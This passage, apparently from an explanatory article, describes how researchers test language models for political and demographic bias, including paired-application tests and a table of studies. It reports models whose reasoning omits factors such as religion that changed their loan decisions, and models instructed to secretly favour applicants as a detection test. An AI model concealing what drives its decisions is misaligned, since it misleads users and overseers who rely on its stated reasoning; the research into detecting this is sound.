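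The rest of the study uses newer models and no assigned politics. The researchers gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's name or religion. They then checked whether that difference changed the model's decision without being mentioned in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

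### Why answers remain the main evidence

The model's reasoning did not mention these influences, but the researchers found them by comparing its decisions. They also tested the method on 40 biases they had planted by instructing Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour or disfavour certain applicants. The method detected 34 of them without access to the model's activations. A test of answers alone can therefore detect a preference that a model conceals, if the preference affects at least some answers and the test varies the attribute that the preference depends on.

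Output tests have other advantages. Users see only a model's answers, so a slant that never appears in them does no harm until something brings it out. Outsiders can study little else in closed models. Reading activations also produces errors, such as the Republican scores Tam's probe gave the even-handed Llama model.

Output tests can't distinguish a model with no political preference from one whose preference doesn't affect its answers under the conditions tested. They also don't show where a behaviour comes from. Timoneda points out that a company can change a model's political answers through training, standing instructions or a filter, and that an outsider usually can't tell which it used.

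Changing the conditions is the best way to separate such models. Anyone can change the question, the user or the amount of pressure. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only if its developer allows it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, and they need the weights to change activations. The table lists studies by the kind of test they used and the condition they changed, and a dash marks a combination that none of them tried.

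| Change | Questionnaires and votes | Requests from opposite sides | Expert standards | Simulated users | What the change would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question format | Debevc and colleagues | – | – | – | Whether a lean depends on having to choose |
| User identity | – | OpenAI (slant of the question only) | – | Timoneda | Whether the model changes its position, or its willingness to take one, to suit the user |
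| Pressure | – | OpenAI (charged wording only) | – | Timoneda | Whether balance lasts when a user insists, and which side appears if it doesn't |
| Further fine-tuning | Graham and colleagues | Phan and colleagues | – | – | How easily balance gives way, and whether it gives way sooner toward one side |
| Internal intervention | Gurgurov and colleagues | – | – | – | Whether political structure can still affect answers, and which side appears if the intervention favours neither |
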